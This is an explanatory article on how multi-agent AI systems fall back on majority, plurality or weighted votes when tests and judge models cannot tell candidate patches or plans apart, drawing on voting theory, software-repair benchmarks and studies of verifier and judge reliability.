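# Falling back on a majority vote when an AI system cannot tell candidate solutions apart

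## What does it mean to fall back on a majority vote?

Some AI systems produce several answers to one problem. They usually try to pick the best one by testing the answers or asking another model to compare them. If there is still no clear winner, some systems fall back on a majority vote and return the answer that most of their agents gave. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a code editor.

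For example, five agents receive the same bug report and separately write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Three of them write the same patch, A, and the other two both write a different one, B. The system applies each patch to a copy of the program and runs every test it has. Both patches pass all the tests, so the results don't favour either one, and the system submits A because more agents proposed it.

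A and B are *candidate solutions*, the answers, plans or patches from which the system must choose. Running the tests is a *technical assessment*, which means any check of a candidate's content. Using a *judge model*, a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between candidates, would also be a technical assessment. The *trigger* is the condition that makes the system switch to another rule, in this case that more than one patch passed. The *fallback* is that other rule, a simpler one that decides when the main method gives no usable result.

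Majority voting is simpler because it ignores the code and counts only how many attempts reached the same solution. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of repair systems, notes that voting needs no extra model capability but is "blind to the content of the patch" and favors whatever the underlying model is biased toward.

Google runs a system called Passerine that repairs bugs in the company's internal code and is quite close to the five-agent example. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes how it starts several repair attempts in parallel and puts the resulting patches through a set of automatic reviewers. One builds the code and runs the tests, another applies simple rules of thumb, and a third is a language model that writes requirements for the fix and rejects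 patches that do not meet them. The system then groups the surviving patches that are identical apart from spacing and naming, and takes one from the largest group. A human developer still has to approve that patch, so a bad pick takes up a reviewer's time but probably does not reach the codebase.

Two more terms come from reliability engineering, the study of how systems keep working when parts of them break. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses *degraded mode* for the state of a system that has lost some of its services but still offers a subset of what its users need. Examples include slow service and emergency service. *Graceful degradation* means designing a system in advance to lose quality in steps instead of stopping. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services advises its customers to design components that keep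 doing their core job when something they depend on becomes unavailable, even if they have to serve slightly stale data (AWS: *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*).

Whether the bug-fixing system enters a degraded mode when it votes is debatable. Every test ran correctly, but the system has no way to tell A from B. The engineering term fits because the output now rests on weaker evidence than usual. It fits less well because a crashed server usually sets off an alarm, while two patches passing the same tests looks like success.

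### Majority, plurality and weighted votes

Patch A won by three votes to two, which is a strict majority. If two agents had written A, one had written B, and two had written patches that failed the tests, A would still lead, but with two votes out of five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes *plurality rule*, under which the option with the most votes wins, from *majority rule*, under which an option needs more than half of the votes and there may be no winner. Writers on AI seldom make this distinction. *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, defines its "majority vote" as the answer that appears most often, which is the usual meaning in the field. Whether A has a majority also depends on who counts as a voter, since it has two votes of five if the failed attempts count and two of three if they do not.

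A majority vote can also end in a tie. If two of five agents write A, two write B, and the fifth agent's patch fails the assessment, the vote is two to two and the system needs another rule to choose between them. Passerine takes the patch with fewer lines, on the theory that it contains fewer unnecessary changes. *AgentFugue* breaks ties by the confidence that the agents report in their own answers. A common recommendation is to use an odd number of agents. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, traces this advice to experiments in which three agents gave a good balance of quality and cost. An odd number helps less when patches are assessed before the vote, because rejecting one patch leaves an even number of votes.

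Plurality voting can also pick an option that would lose a direct contest against each of its rivals, a well-known weakness when there are three or more options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters rank three candidates. Eight put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins. Yet 13 of the 21 prefer B to A, and 13 prefer C to A. An AI system that counts proposals cannot detect when this happens, because each agent submits one answer and does not rank the others.

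Something similar happened at Google. Developers wanted each fix to come with a new test that reproduces the bug, and the agents began to write such tests. Cheng and colleagues explain that test code varies more than the code of the fix, so patches with tests split into many small groups and lost to larger groups of patches without tests. The rule favouring shorter patches also counted against them. The vote therefore worked against the patches that developers preferred, which shows that the choice of what counts as "the same answer" can decide the winner. The team built new selectors that compare only the fix and treat the presence of a test separately. With the best of these, the share of selected patches that had both a plausible fix and a plausible test rose from 0.08 to 0.16.

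A *weighted vote* gives some votes more influence than others. *AgentFugue* defines a version in which each answer's score is the sum of the confidence scores of the agents that gave it. If three agents choose A with confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, A scores 1.6. If two agents choose B with confidences of 0.9 each, B scores 1.8 and wins despite having fewer supporters. Whether this improves on an unweighted vote depends on whether more confident answers are more likely to be correct, and language models tend to be overconfident. Tillmann describes a comparison by Chen and colleagues of an unweighted vote, a vote weighted by raw confidence, and a vote weighted by confidence corrected for overconfidence. The corrected version did slightly better than the other two.

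### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785 and belongs to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group votes on two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half.
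- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the sum is short. The majority is right when three, four or all five voters are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
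- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The factors 10 and 5 are the number of ways to pick which three, or which four, of the five voters are right. The total is 0.837, so five voters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 83.7% of the time.

That figure is an average over close votes and lopsided ones, and the two differ a lot. The same numbers give the following breakdown.

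| Split of the five votes | How often it occurs | How often the larger side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% |

In the opening example, the agents voted three to two for patch A. Even if both of Condorcet's conditions held, patch A would have only a 70% chance of being right, which is no better than a single agent's overall accuracy. A system that reports the average accuracy of its votes will therefore overstate the reliability of a narrow one.

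When the competence condition fails, a majority vote can do worse than a single voter. If each of the five voters is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16.3% of the time. The independence condition can fail even when agents never communicate, because sharing the same evidence or training can lead them to make correlated errors, meaning errors that they make together more often than independent agents would.

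Software patches also don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Condorcet's jury chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, but two patches that pass every test may both be wrong, in which case no method of choosing between them helps, or both be acceptable, in which case the vote hardly matters. The restriction to two options is less serious, because Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to plurality votes among several options. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, which can be true of voters who are right less than half the time.

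### How common voting is

The best figures on how often systems use a majority vote come from research on *multi-agent debate*, in which several language models exchange arguments, usually over several rounds, before the system settles on an answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies published between 2023 and 2025, covering 151 distinct designs. Only 97 of the designs specify a rule for reaching the final answer. Majority vote is the most common rule, at 46.4%, followed by consensus, where the agents talk until they all agree, at 20.6%. In 13.4% a judge evaluates the arguments, in 10.3% the agents score the answers, in 5.2% they cast weighted votes, and in 4.1% the system averages numerical answers.

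The same paper reports that the group of agents has the final say in 52.3% of the designs and a judge does in 39.1%. Only 4.0% are hybrids, which usually seek a collective decision first and call in a judge if there is a tie or no consensus.

These percentages count published designs, so they show what researchers tend to build but give little indication of how many real decisions a vote settles. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality here, because Motger and colleagues conclude that the field adopted its standard design, including voting, by convention and without systematic comparison. Most of the debates also run every agent on the same underlying model, so the agents are hardly the independent voters Condorcet assumed.

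Voting is also common in software repair. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of systems entered in a public benchmark of real software bugs, found several that choose their final patch by majority vote.

### Main method or fallback

In many of these designs the vote is the main method: the agents answer every question, and the system counts their answers. To measure how good the vote is, one can run the system on questions with known answers and compare its accuracy with the average accuracy of a single agent. *AgentFugue* uses that average as its reference point because a rule that cannot beat it gains nothing from using several agents.

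A fallback vote is used only for cases that something else failed to settle. Tillmann describes a debate system by Xiong and colleagues that accepts the agents' answer if they reach consensus and turns to a second rule if the rounds run out first. Xiong and colleagues tried both a majority vote and a judge as the second rule, and the judge did better. In code repair, *InfCode-C++* (2025) presents a system that discards every patch that fails a test and starts a vote only if more than one patch remains. This "vote" is closer to a judge model than to a count of proposals, because a language model scores each patch on criteria such as how well it matches the bug report and how small it is.

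The label designers give a vote may not match how it works in practice. Passerine always votes as its final step, but the vote affects the outcome only when different patches survive review, so it works as a fallback. Conversely, if the tests are so weak that almost everything passes, a vote meant for rare ties will determine most of the choices.

The accuracy of such a system depends on how accurate its technical assessment and its vote are, and on how often it falls back on the vote. Let *f* be the *fallback rate*, the share of all decisions that the vote makes. If the technical assessment is right with probability *a* on the cases it decides, and the vote is right with probability *v* on the rest, the whole system is right with probability (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *v*. Suppose the assessment is right 95% of the time and the vote 60%. The system is then right about 93% of the time with a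 fallback rate of 5%, but only 74% of the time with a fallback rate of 60%.

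## How does such a fallback work, step by step?

*Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network* (Shit and Subudhi, 2025) presents a design for getting large groups of language-model agents to settle on one answer, with a majority vote as the last resort. The paper describes the design in both prose and pseudocode, but the two descriptions differ on when the system votes and how it counts the votes.

Suppose eleven agents must plan how to move a company's database to new servers. The five agents in cluster A propose moving everything in one weekend (plan X). The three agents in cluster B and the three in cluster C all propose moving the data in stages (plan Y).

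1. The system forms the clusters. It scores each agent on expertise, past performance and relevance to the task, then puts similar agents together. Each cluster should have three to five members. The starting number of clusters is the square root of the number of agents, rounded down, which gives three clusters for eleven agents.
2. Each cluster votes internally. An agent's vote counts for its confidence multiplied by its past accuracy. If the cluster doesn't reach the required level of agreement, it tries again with a threshold 5% lower. It then passes up one solution and a number for its "consensus strength". Shit and Subudhi give no formula for this number, but it presumably measures how firmly the members back the solution.
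3. One representative per cluster joins a debate. Each argues for its own solution, reads the other arguments and revises. The debate ends after a planned number of rounds, or earlier if 70% of the time limit has passed when a new round is due to start.
4. The system groups revised solutions that are similar enough and takes one candidate from each group. A candidate's score is its total similarity to all the debated solutions.
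5. Three checks follow: whether the candidate is technically feasible, whether it fits earlier decisions, and whether there are enough resources for it. The system drops any candidate that fails a check and multiplies the scores of the rest by a bonus. The highest score wins.
6. If no candidate passes, the system falls back on a vote among the solutions that the clusters proposed before the debate.

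This is the order in the pseudocode. The last step is odd because the system checks the revised plans but votes on the original ones. If the debate left a plan unchanged, the system may choose it after just rejecting it as unworkable, and if the debate changed the plan, the system may choose an original version it never checked.

After the decision, the system updates its record of how reliable each agent is. The update uses the clusters' proposals, the final decision and the stored history, but no outside evidence of whether the decision was right. Shit and Subudhi don't give the calculation. If agents are rated more reliable for supporting the winning proposal, then winning a fallback vote would also give them more weight in the next decision.

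### Why the design includes a fallback

Shit and Subudhi want a system that always finishes. They point out that repeated voting can stall when agents can't resolve a dispute, and that debates can go in circles. One of their design's four principles, "graceful degradation", is that the system should keep working under time limits and network partitions, failures that cut some agents off from the others.

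The argument that a cluster will reach agreement rests on a formula. If the chance of agreement in any one round is *p*, and there are at most *k* rounds, the probability of agreement is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, this is 83% after five rounds and 97% after ten. The formula never reaches 100%, and it assumes that the chance of agreement stays at least as high in later rounds, which may not hold for agents that have already argued for a while. Guaranteeing an answer therefore requires a rule that works without agreement. A vote count is such a rule, because some solution always has the highest total or ties for it.

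But the guarantee fails if one representative never replies, because the pseudocode checks the clock only between rounds. The debate then hangs and the vote never starts. The prose description mentions "dynamic timeouts", which could fix this, but the pseudocode has no timeout for a single reply. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, a 2026 paper on verifying how agents exchange messages, notes the same problem in an example where two models discuss a medical diagnosis for a limited number of rounds. The limit is "not a termination guarantee for individual LLM calls".

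The pseudocode also does not use the vote for the emergencies that Shit and Subudhi have in mind. When time runs short, the system stops the debate, then groups and checks the solutions as they stand. The pseudocode has no separate branch for a network failure. The vote helps only when every candidate has failed the checks.

The procedure can also finish with a bad answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that in agent systems generally, most of the agents may happen to arrive at the same wrong solution. The diagnosis example handles disagreement more cautiously, returning "unknown" if the two models never agree.

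### Where the prose and the pseudocode differ

| | Prose | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The technical assessment "fails to separate the solutions" | No candidate passes all three checks |
| Votes | Cluster representatives vote | Each cluster counts for its size times its consensus strength |
| Ties | Solution complexity, resources needed and the cluster's past performance decide | No rule |

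The most important difference is what triggers the vote. If plans X and Y both pass every check, the assessment hasn't separated them, so the representatives vote under the prose description. In the pseudocode, the system picks the plan with the higher similarity score without a vote. If both plans fail, the pseudocode calls for a vote, and the prose arguably does too, since the assessment still hasn't separated them.

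If the vote is between two plans that passed, either might be fine, as with software patches that pass the same tests, but if both plans failed, the system has reason to think they are bad. Accuracy on one kind of vote would be a poor guide to accuracy on the other, so anyone who reports how well this fallback works needs to state whether it was triggered by plans that passed or plans that failed.

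The tie-breakers are also incomplete. The prose doesn't give their order, or say whether a simpler solution beats a more complex one. (An agent that knew the rules could tailor its proposal to them.)

### Three ways to count the same votes

Now suppose the three clusters' plans go to a vote. Cluster A has a consensus strength of 0.6, B has 0.9 and C has 0.8. Multiplying size by strength gives A a weight of 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, B a weight of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and C a weight of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

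| Counting rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per representative | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Add the cluster weights | 3.0 | 5.1 | Y |
| Follow the pseudocode literally | 3.0 | 2.4 | X |

The last result comes from one line of the pseudocode, which sets a solution's vote count to the weight of the current cluster when it should add that weight to the count. The program stores 2.7 for plan Y at cluster B, then replaces it with 2.4 at cluster C. In Python, likewise, storing a value under a name already in use discards the old value. Reversing the order of B and C would leave Y with 2.7, and X would still win.

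This is almost certainly a slip, since a vote makes no sense if a second supporter erases the first. Comparable methods add the votes together. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) sums the weights behind each answer, as *AgentFugue* does. The pseudocode for choosing between programs in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Mahmud, Duan and Yang, 2025) starts each total at zero, adds to it in a loop and then calls a tie-breaking function. A programmer or coding agent who copied the line from Shit and Subudhi would get a system that runs without errors but sometimes picks the wrong winner.

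Correcting the line would not be enough if B and C had worded plan Y differently. Only identical solutions are counted together, so support for Y would split, as it did for Passerine's patches with tests. B's version would get 2.7, C's would get 2.4, and X would win again with 3.0. The obvious fix is to group similar solutions before counting. The Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network already does this for the debated solutions, but not for the original ones used in the fallback vote.

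Giving each cluster's representative one vote ignores how large and how united the cluster was. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine agents in three groups of three. If two groups split 2 to 1 in favor of an option and the third opposes it 3 to 0, the option wins two of the three groups with only four of the nine votes. Deciding by groups changes the outcome in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns. When each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the error rate rises from 1.96% to 3.02%. Passing up the vote counts from each group avoids this problem completely.

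Multiplying by strength keeps more of that information, but it lets one confident cluster overrule the others. If A had a strength of 1.0, and B and C had 0.8 each, X would win by 5.0 to 4.8, even though two of the three clusters, with six of the eleven agents, proposed Y. The evidence on whether confidence weighting helps is mixed. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled several answers from one model at a time. With their best confidence measure, a weighted vote over 10 answers was as accurate as a plain vote over an average of 18.6. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, the same confidence signal favored correct answers with the reasoning mode off and wrong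 answers with it on. Shit and Subudhi did not compare their weighting with a plain vote, so there is little reason to assume that it helps.

### Agreement also decides the normal route

The main method rewards agreement, as the fallback vote does. Step 4 scores each candidate by its similarity to the other solutions, so a plan that resembles many others starts with a higher score. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) shows that choosing the most typical answer in this way generalizes majority voting. If similarity can only be 1 (identical) or 0 (different), the most typical answer is the one that most agents gave.

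Suppose that after the debate, B and C have versions of plan Y with a similarity of 0.8, and X has a similarity of 0.3 to each. Counting a plan's similarity to itself as 1, either version of Y scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, and X scores 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. If both plans pass the checks and get the same bonus, Y wins. X could overtake it only with a bonus about 31% larger. Shit and Subudhi don't say how large the bonus is or whether it varies between plans that pass. If it doesn't vary, the checks only remove bad candidates, and the choice among the rest depends on agreement.

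There is an exception when the agreement is perfect. The pseudocode collects the debated solutions in a mathematical set, which holds each item only once. If B and C finish with exactly the same plan, the set contains one X and one Y, with equal scores. The prose calls for a vote in this situation, but the pseudocode has no vote at that point. A simple implementation would probably return whichever plan came first in its list.

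Choosing typical answers can work well. Choi and Li found that picking the most typical of 16 attempts by a Qwen model raised the share of programming problems solved to 75.6%, from an average of 69.9% for a single attempt. Mahmud and colleagues compared programs from several models and solved 90.2% of the problems in a standard benchmark, against 83.5% for the best single model. They state that their method depends on the models not making identical mistakes.

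That assumption is harder to defend in the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network, because the representatives read each other's arguments before the system compares their solutions. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate mathematically. In its model, an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from round to round, and most of the gain in accuracy comes from the vote. If real agents behave like this, debate could make their solutions more alike without making them better. The similarity scores would then rise, but the evidence for the winner would be no stronger. A log that recorded only the final vote as a fallback would also miss most of the decisions settled by agreement.

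### What the simulation measured

Shit and Subudhi tested the design in a simulation with 10 to 1,000 agents. They recorded the number of messages, the time to reach a decision, and the number and size of the clusters. With 1,000 agents, the system used about 310 messages. In a separate comparison, 100 agents handled 25 tasks with an average of 10 messages, compared with 10,000 for a baseline in which every agent communicates with every other. Decisions took an average of 0.034 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the baseline.

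These results cover only the time and messages needed for coordination, and even these figures leave questions open. Three hundredths of a second is too short for language models to write several rounds of arguments, so the simulation almost certainly did not include real debates. Ten messages is too few for each of 100 agents to have sent a vote, which suggests that the count leaves out communication inside the clusters.

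The simulated clusters were also much larger than the design allows. The 1,000 agents formed 31 clusters of about 32 agents each, in line with the square-root rule, but the limit of five agents per cluster would require at least 200 clusters. A fallback vote in the system as described would therefore involve more than six times as many representatives as in the one Shit and Subudhi simulated.

They report a probability of "convergence" above 95%, meaning that the agents settle on a solution, whether or not it is correct. They did not measure how often the system reached the fallback or whether the chosen solutions were correct, so we cannot work out from their results how much the fallback helps or harms the system as a whole.

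## Why can tests and judges fail to separate candidates?

Descriptions of the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network differ on whether it votes when every plan fails the checks or when several plans pass them. These are two of at least five ways an assessment can end without a clear winner.

| Outcome | If the assessment is sound | If the assessment is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates pass | All of them are acceptable | The tests miss a flaw |
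| No candidate passes | All of them are wrong | The tests reject correct work |
| The scores are nearly equal | The candidates are about equally good | Scores vary more between runs than between candidates |
| The judge declares a tie, or changes its choice when the order changes | The candidates are about equally good | The judge favors a position, such as whichever candidate comes first |
| The assessor times out or returns unreadable output | Does not apply | The assessor broke down, and the candidates may be good or bad |

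These differences affect how accurate a vote is likely to be. As with the database plans, a vote between patches A and B is more likely to pick a correct patch if both passed than if both failed. If the test program crashes before testing either patch, it provides no information about them, so the vote should be about as accurate as on any other bug, unless crashes are more common on hard bugs.

One trigger often covers all of these cases because programs look for a tied top score. A simple program scores each candidate and starts the vote if more than one has the highest score. Two patches that pass the test each score 1, and two that fail each score 0. If the program records a missing result as 0, two patches that were never tested also score 0 each, and the log shows a tie in all three cases.

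Nearly equal scores can keep the program from falling back on a vote. If a judge model gives candidate A 0.71 and candidate B 0.70, the program picks A, even if the judge would reverse the two scores on a second run.

### Agentless: tests first, then a vote

Agentless, a software-repair system from 2024, is a simple example of filtering by tests and then voting on what remains (fault-tolerance engineers call this acceptance voting). Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, had the model GPT-4o write 40 patches for each of 300 real bug reports in a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. The system chose one patch per report in three steps:

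1. Regression tests, which check that old features still work. The system runs the project's existing tests on the original code and keeps the ones that pass. A language model removes any test that a correct fix might have to break. The system runs the rest on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
2. A reproduction test, which checks that the bug is gone. The project has no such test yet because the bug is new, so the model writes 40 attempts at one. The system discards those that don't show the bug in the original code, then picks the test that the model wrote most often. It keeps the patches that pass this test. If none pass, it ignores the test.
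3. A majority vote. The system removes differences in spacing and comments, then takes the patch that appears most often.

These rules always leave at least one patch to vote on. Step 1 keeps the patches with the fewest failures, so some survive even if every patch breaks an old feature. Step 2 treats the test as faulty if every patch fails it. That is sensible on a benchmark that counts only solved problems, because a wrong patch scores no worse than no patch. In a company's codebase, it could mean submitting a patch that had failed every relevant check.

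The system votes on the reproduction test as well as the patch. If the model usually misreads the bug report in the same way, the winning test and the winning patch may both contain that mistake.

Xia and colleagues measured what each step adds:

| How the system chose a patch | Issues fixed, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 |
| Regression tests, then vote | 81 |
| Regression tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 |
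| Perfect choice among the patches | 126 |

For 126 issues, at least one of the patches was correct. The vote alone failed to select a correct patch for 49 of these issues, and adding both kinds of test recovered 19. Generating more than about 40 patches brought no further improvement. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the vote, because a correct patch that turns up late can rarely overtake a different patch that already has many copies.

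The reproduction tests were much less reliable than this gain suggests. The system produced a test that showed the bug for 213 of the 300 issues. When Xia and colleagues applied the developers' fix, only 94 of those tests passed. The other 119 failed on a correct solution, partly because bug reports often leave out details that a complete test would need. So when no patch passes a test like this, the test is quite likely to be wrong.

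Such poor tests still added 15 fixes. This must be partly because the system ignores any test that rejects every patch, so those tests do no harm. Tests do harm when they reject the correct patches and accept a wrong one.

### Why tests give the same result for good and bad patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how well model-written tests tell patches apart. They had a coding model make 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that human developers had screened. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems. On a subset of the problems, they compared tests from three sources: a model they trained to write tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later version of Agentless.

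For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. In a set of ten tests, that means at most one test could tell the two patches apart. Many of the tests passed on the original, buggy code, so they were not testing for the bug. Many others failed on the correct solution, mainly because the tests contained errors.

Jain and colleagues call a test *toxic* if an incorrect patch passes it and a correct one fails it. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a small group of problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests. Even that share matters when so few tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. If one test in ten favors the correct patch and another favors the incorrect one, the two cancel out and the patches tie.

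These results come from older models, and newer ones probably write better tests. But tests that experts wrote by hand also accept bad solutions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined official verifiers, the programs that decide whether an AI system has solved a benchmark task. They took a solution known to be correct and damaged it slightly, for example by removing one step or changing one value. They call the result a near-miss, and a good verifier should reject it.

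On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the verifiers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one near-miss, though they rejected an agent that did nothing. On average, they caught only 53% of the near-misses. In another 24 tasks, the right response leaves the company's database unchanged, so comparing the database before and after cannot distinguish a correct response from no response. For 23 of the 24, the verifier had no other check and gave full marks for doing nothing.

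DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had the strongest verifiers that Zhang and colleagues examined, yet for 36 of 106 tasks the verifier gave the correct patch full marks even when one block of its changes was missing. If a system used these tests to choose between the complete and incomplete patches, both would pass and the system would start a vote. The incomplete patch would win if more agents had left out the block than included it. *EGSS* (2026), a paper on repair agents, calls this kind of shared mistake a consensus error and notes that neither voting nor collaboration between agents removes it.

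Verifiers written by AI models tend to make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that helps a coding agent write verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the resulting verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. This suggests that hand-written tests will more often pass several candidates, while generated tests will more often pass none. The researchers constructed most of the candidates, such as reference solutions, empty runs and corrupted outputs. Real attempts by agents may be harder to judge, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use.

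### Using a model to break ties between tests

A system can also choose between patches that pass the same tests without taking a vote. Jain and colleagues trained a second model to read the bug report, the agent's record of its work and the final patch, and to estimate the probability that the patch is correct. Their *hybrid verifier* adds this probability to the number of tests the patch passes.

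Suppose patches A and B both pass eight tests, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.60. Patch C passes seven tests, and the model gives it 0.95. The totals are 8.35 for A, 8.60 for B and 7.95 for C, so B wins. Because the probability can never exceed 1, it can't outweigh a whole test, and in effect it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

The same arithmetic shows why toxic tests are dangerous. Adding one toxic test that A passes and B fails would make the totals 9.35 for A and 8.60 for B. A would then win even though the model rated B higher, and no probability the model could give B would change that. The hybrid verifier reduces this risk by considering only the patches that the model ranks highest, which raised the share of problems solved from 49.8% to 51.0%.

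Choosing by tests alone solved 43.7% of the problems, and choosing by the model alone solved 42.8%. Combining them solved 51.0%, which makes sense because the two methods have different weaknesses. Tests check what the code does but produce many ties. The model rarely produces an exact tie, but the agent's description of its own work can sway it. When Jain and colleagues showed the model only the patch, without the record of how the agent wrote it, the model's result fell to 37.6%. But in one case where the model accepted a wrong patch, it had given the most weight to passages in which the agent said the fix worked.

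Using a model to break every tie hides how close the candidates were. For example, if A and B pass the same tests and the model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50, the hybrid verifier picks A and doesn't report the near tie.

More tests can also help. With 16 attempts per problem, selecting with the hybrid verifier solved 47.6% of problems. Five more patch attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less. When tests produce a tie, writing another test may therefore be better than collecting more votes.

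### What later repair systems do

Other systems use a language model to take the vote. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* describes how Augment Agent, a commercial coding system, shows OpenAI's o1 model the bug report and all the candidate patches and asks it to pick the majority solution. A model can recognize that two differently written patches do the same thing, which an exact comparison would miss. But it can also miscount, or choose the patch it rates highest instead of the most common one.

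ByteDance's coding agent, Trae, first used Augment's method. Its developers dropped it after results got worse as the number of candidates grew, perhaps because a long list of patches is hard to compare in one pass. Gao and Tian (2025), in *Trae Agent*, released the system as open source. It replaces the old vote with a *selector agent*, which converts each patch into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure that leaves out details such as spacing. The selector groups patches with equivalent trees and takes the most common version before running a further check. A separate tester agent selects the regression tests that the system uses to rank patches. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) points out that Trae runs these tests only when it ranks finished patches, so they can't help an agent correct a patch while writing it.

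Comparing syntax trees makes the count more reliable, but it doesn't show whether two patches behave the same way. If one agent fixes a bug with a loop and another gets the same result with a built-in function, their trees differ, so the patches count as different answers. If two agents write the same incorrect code, their patches still count as agreeing.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods on the same patches. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder, each made 16 attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the share of problems solved.

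| How the system chose a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Closest to a patch written by a stronger model | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge model's score for the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge model's score against a checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

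Choosing the most typical patch, a method similar to majority voting, did almost as well as running generated tests. This fits the finding that most such tests don't distinguish between candidates. The best method used a checklist that an agent wrote after exploring the code, with items such as whether the patch meets every requirement in the bug report. A checklist with weighted items allows many possible scores, so it produces fewer ties than a handful of tests.

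A checklist can also separate patches that pass the same tests, though not always for good reasons. In one study, GPT-5 reviewed patches that passed the official tests but scored badly on the checklist. It rated 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, such as a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as requiring one particular way to write the fix. The checklists and scores came from stronger models than the ones that wrote the patches, so a system whose judge is no better than its coders would probably gain less.

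### When a judge model ties or contradicts itself

A judge model often compares two candidates at a time. Many models favor either the first or the second candidate shown, so a common precaution is to run the comparison twice, swapping the order. If the judge picks the same candidate both times, that candidate wins. If it picks the one shown first both times, each candidate gets one vote and the result is a tie.

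Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied these ties in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. In one experiment, a Qwen model compared pairs of answers to 40 questions for which the better answer was known. Each decision used four calls to the model, with two wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers for each wording. They then lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.

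Whether the lower temperature made the judge more accurate depended on how the system handled two-to-two splits. With the same votes, accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points if a split counted as no decision, but rose by 7.97 points if the system flipped a coin.

A coin flip turns half of the ties into correct answers, so it adds half the tie rate to the accuracy. At the lower temperature, the tie rate rose from 19.06% to 38.75%, and half of that increase accounts for the 9.84-point gap between the two changes in accuracy. Neither change is statistically clear on its own, since both margins of error include zero, but the gap is clear and also appeared in tests on new questions. For a Gemma model, which produced few ties at either temperature, the gap was only 0.47 points.

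In most of these ties, the judge's preference for a position was stronger than its preference for either answer. Feng and colleagues examined 929 two-to-two splits from the Qwen model at the lower temperature. In 905 of them, the model had picked whichever answer came first in all four calls.

They also show mathematically how such a preference can hide a judge's ability. Take two judges that each pick the correct answer 60% of the time on average. The steady judge does so in either order. The position-biased judge always picks the correct answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. With two calls in each order, the results are:

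| | Steady judge | Position-biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins outright | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Two-to-two split | 34.6% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy if a coin decides splits | 64.8% | 68.0% |

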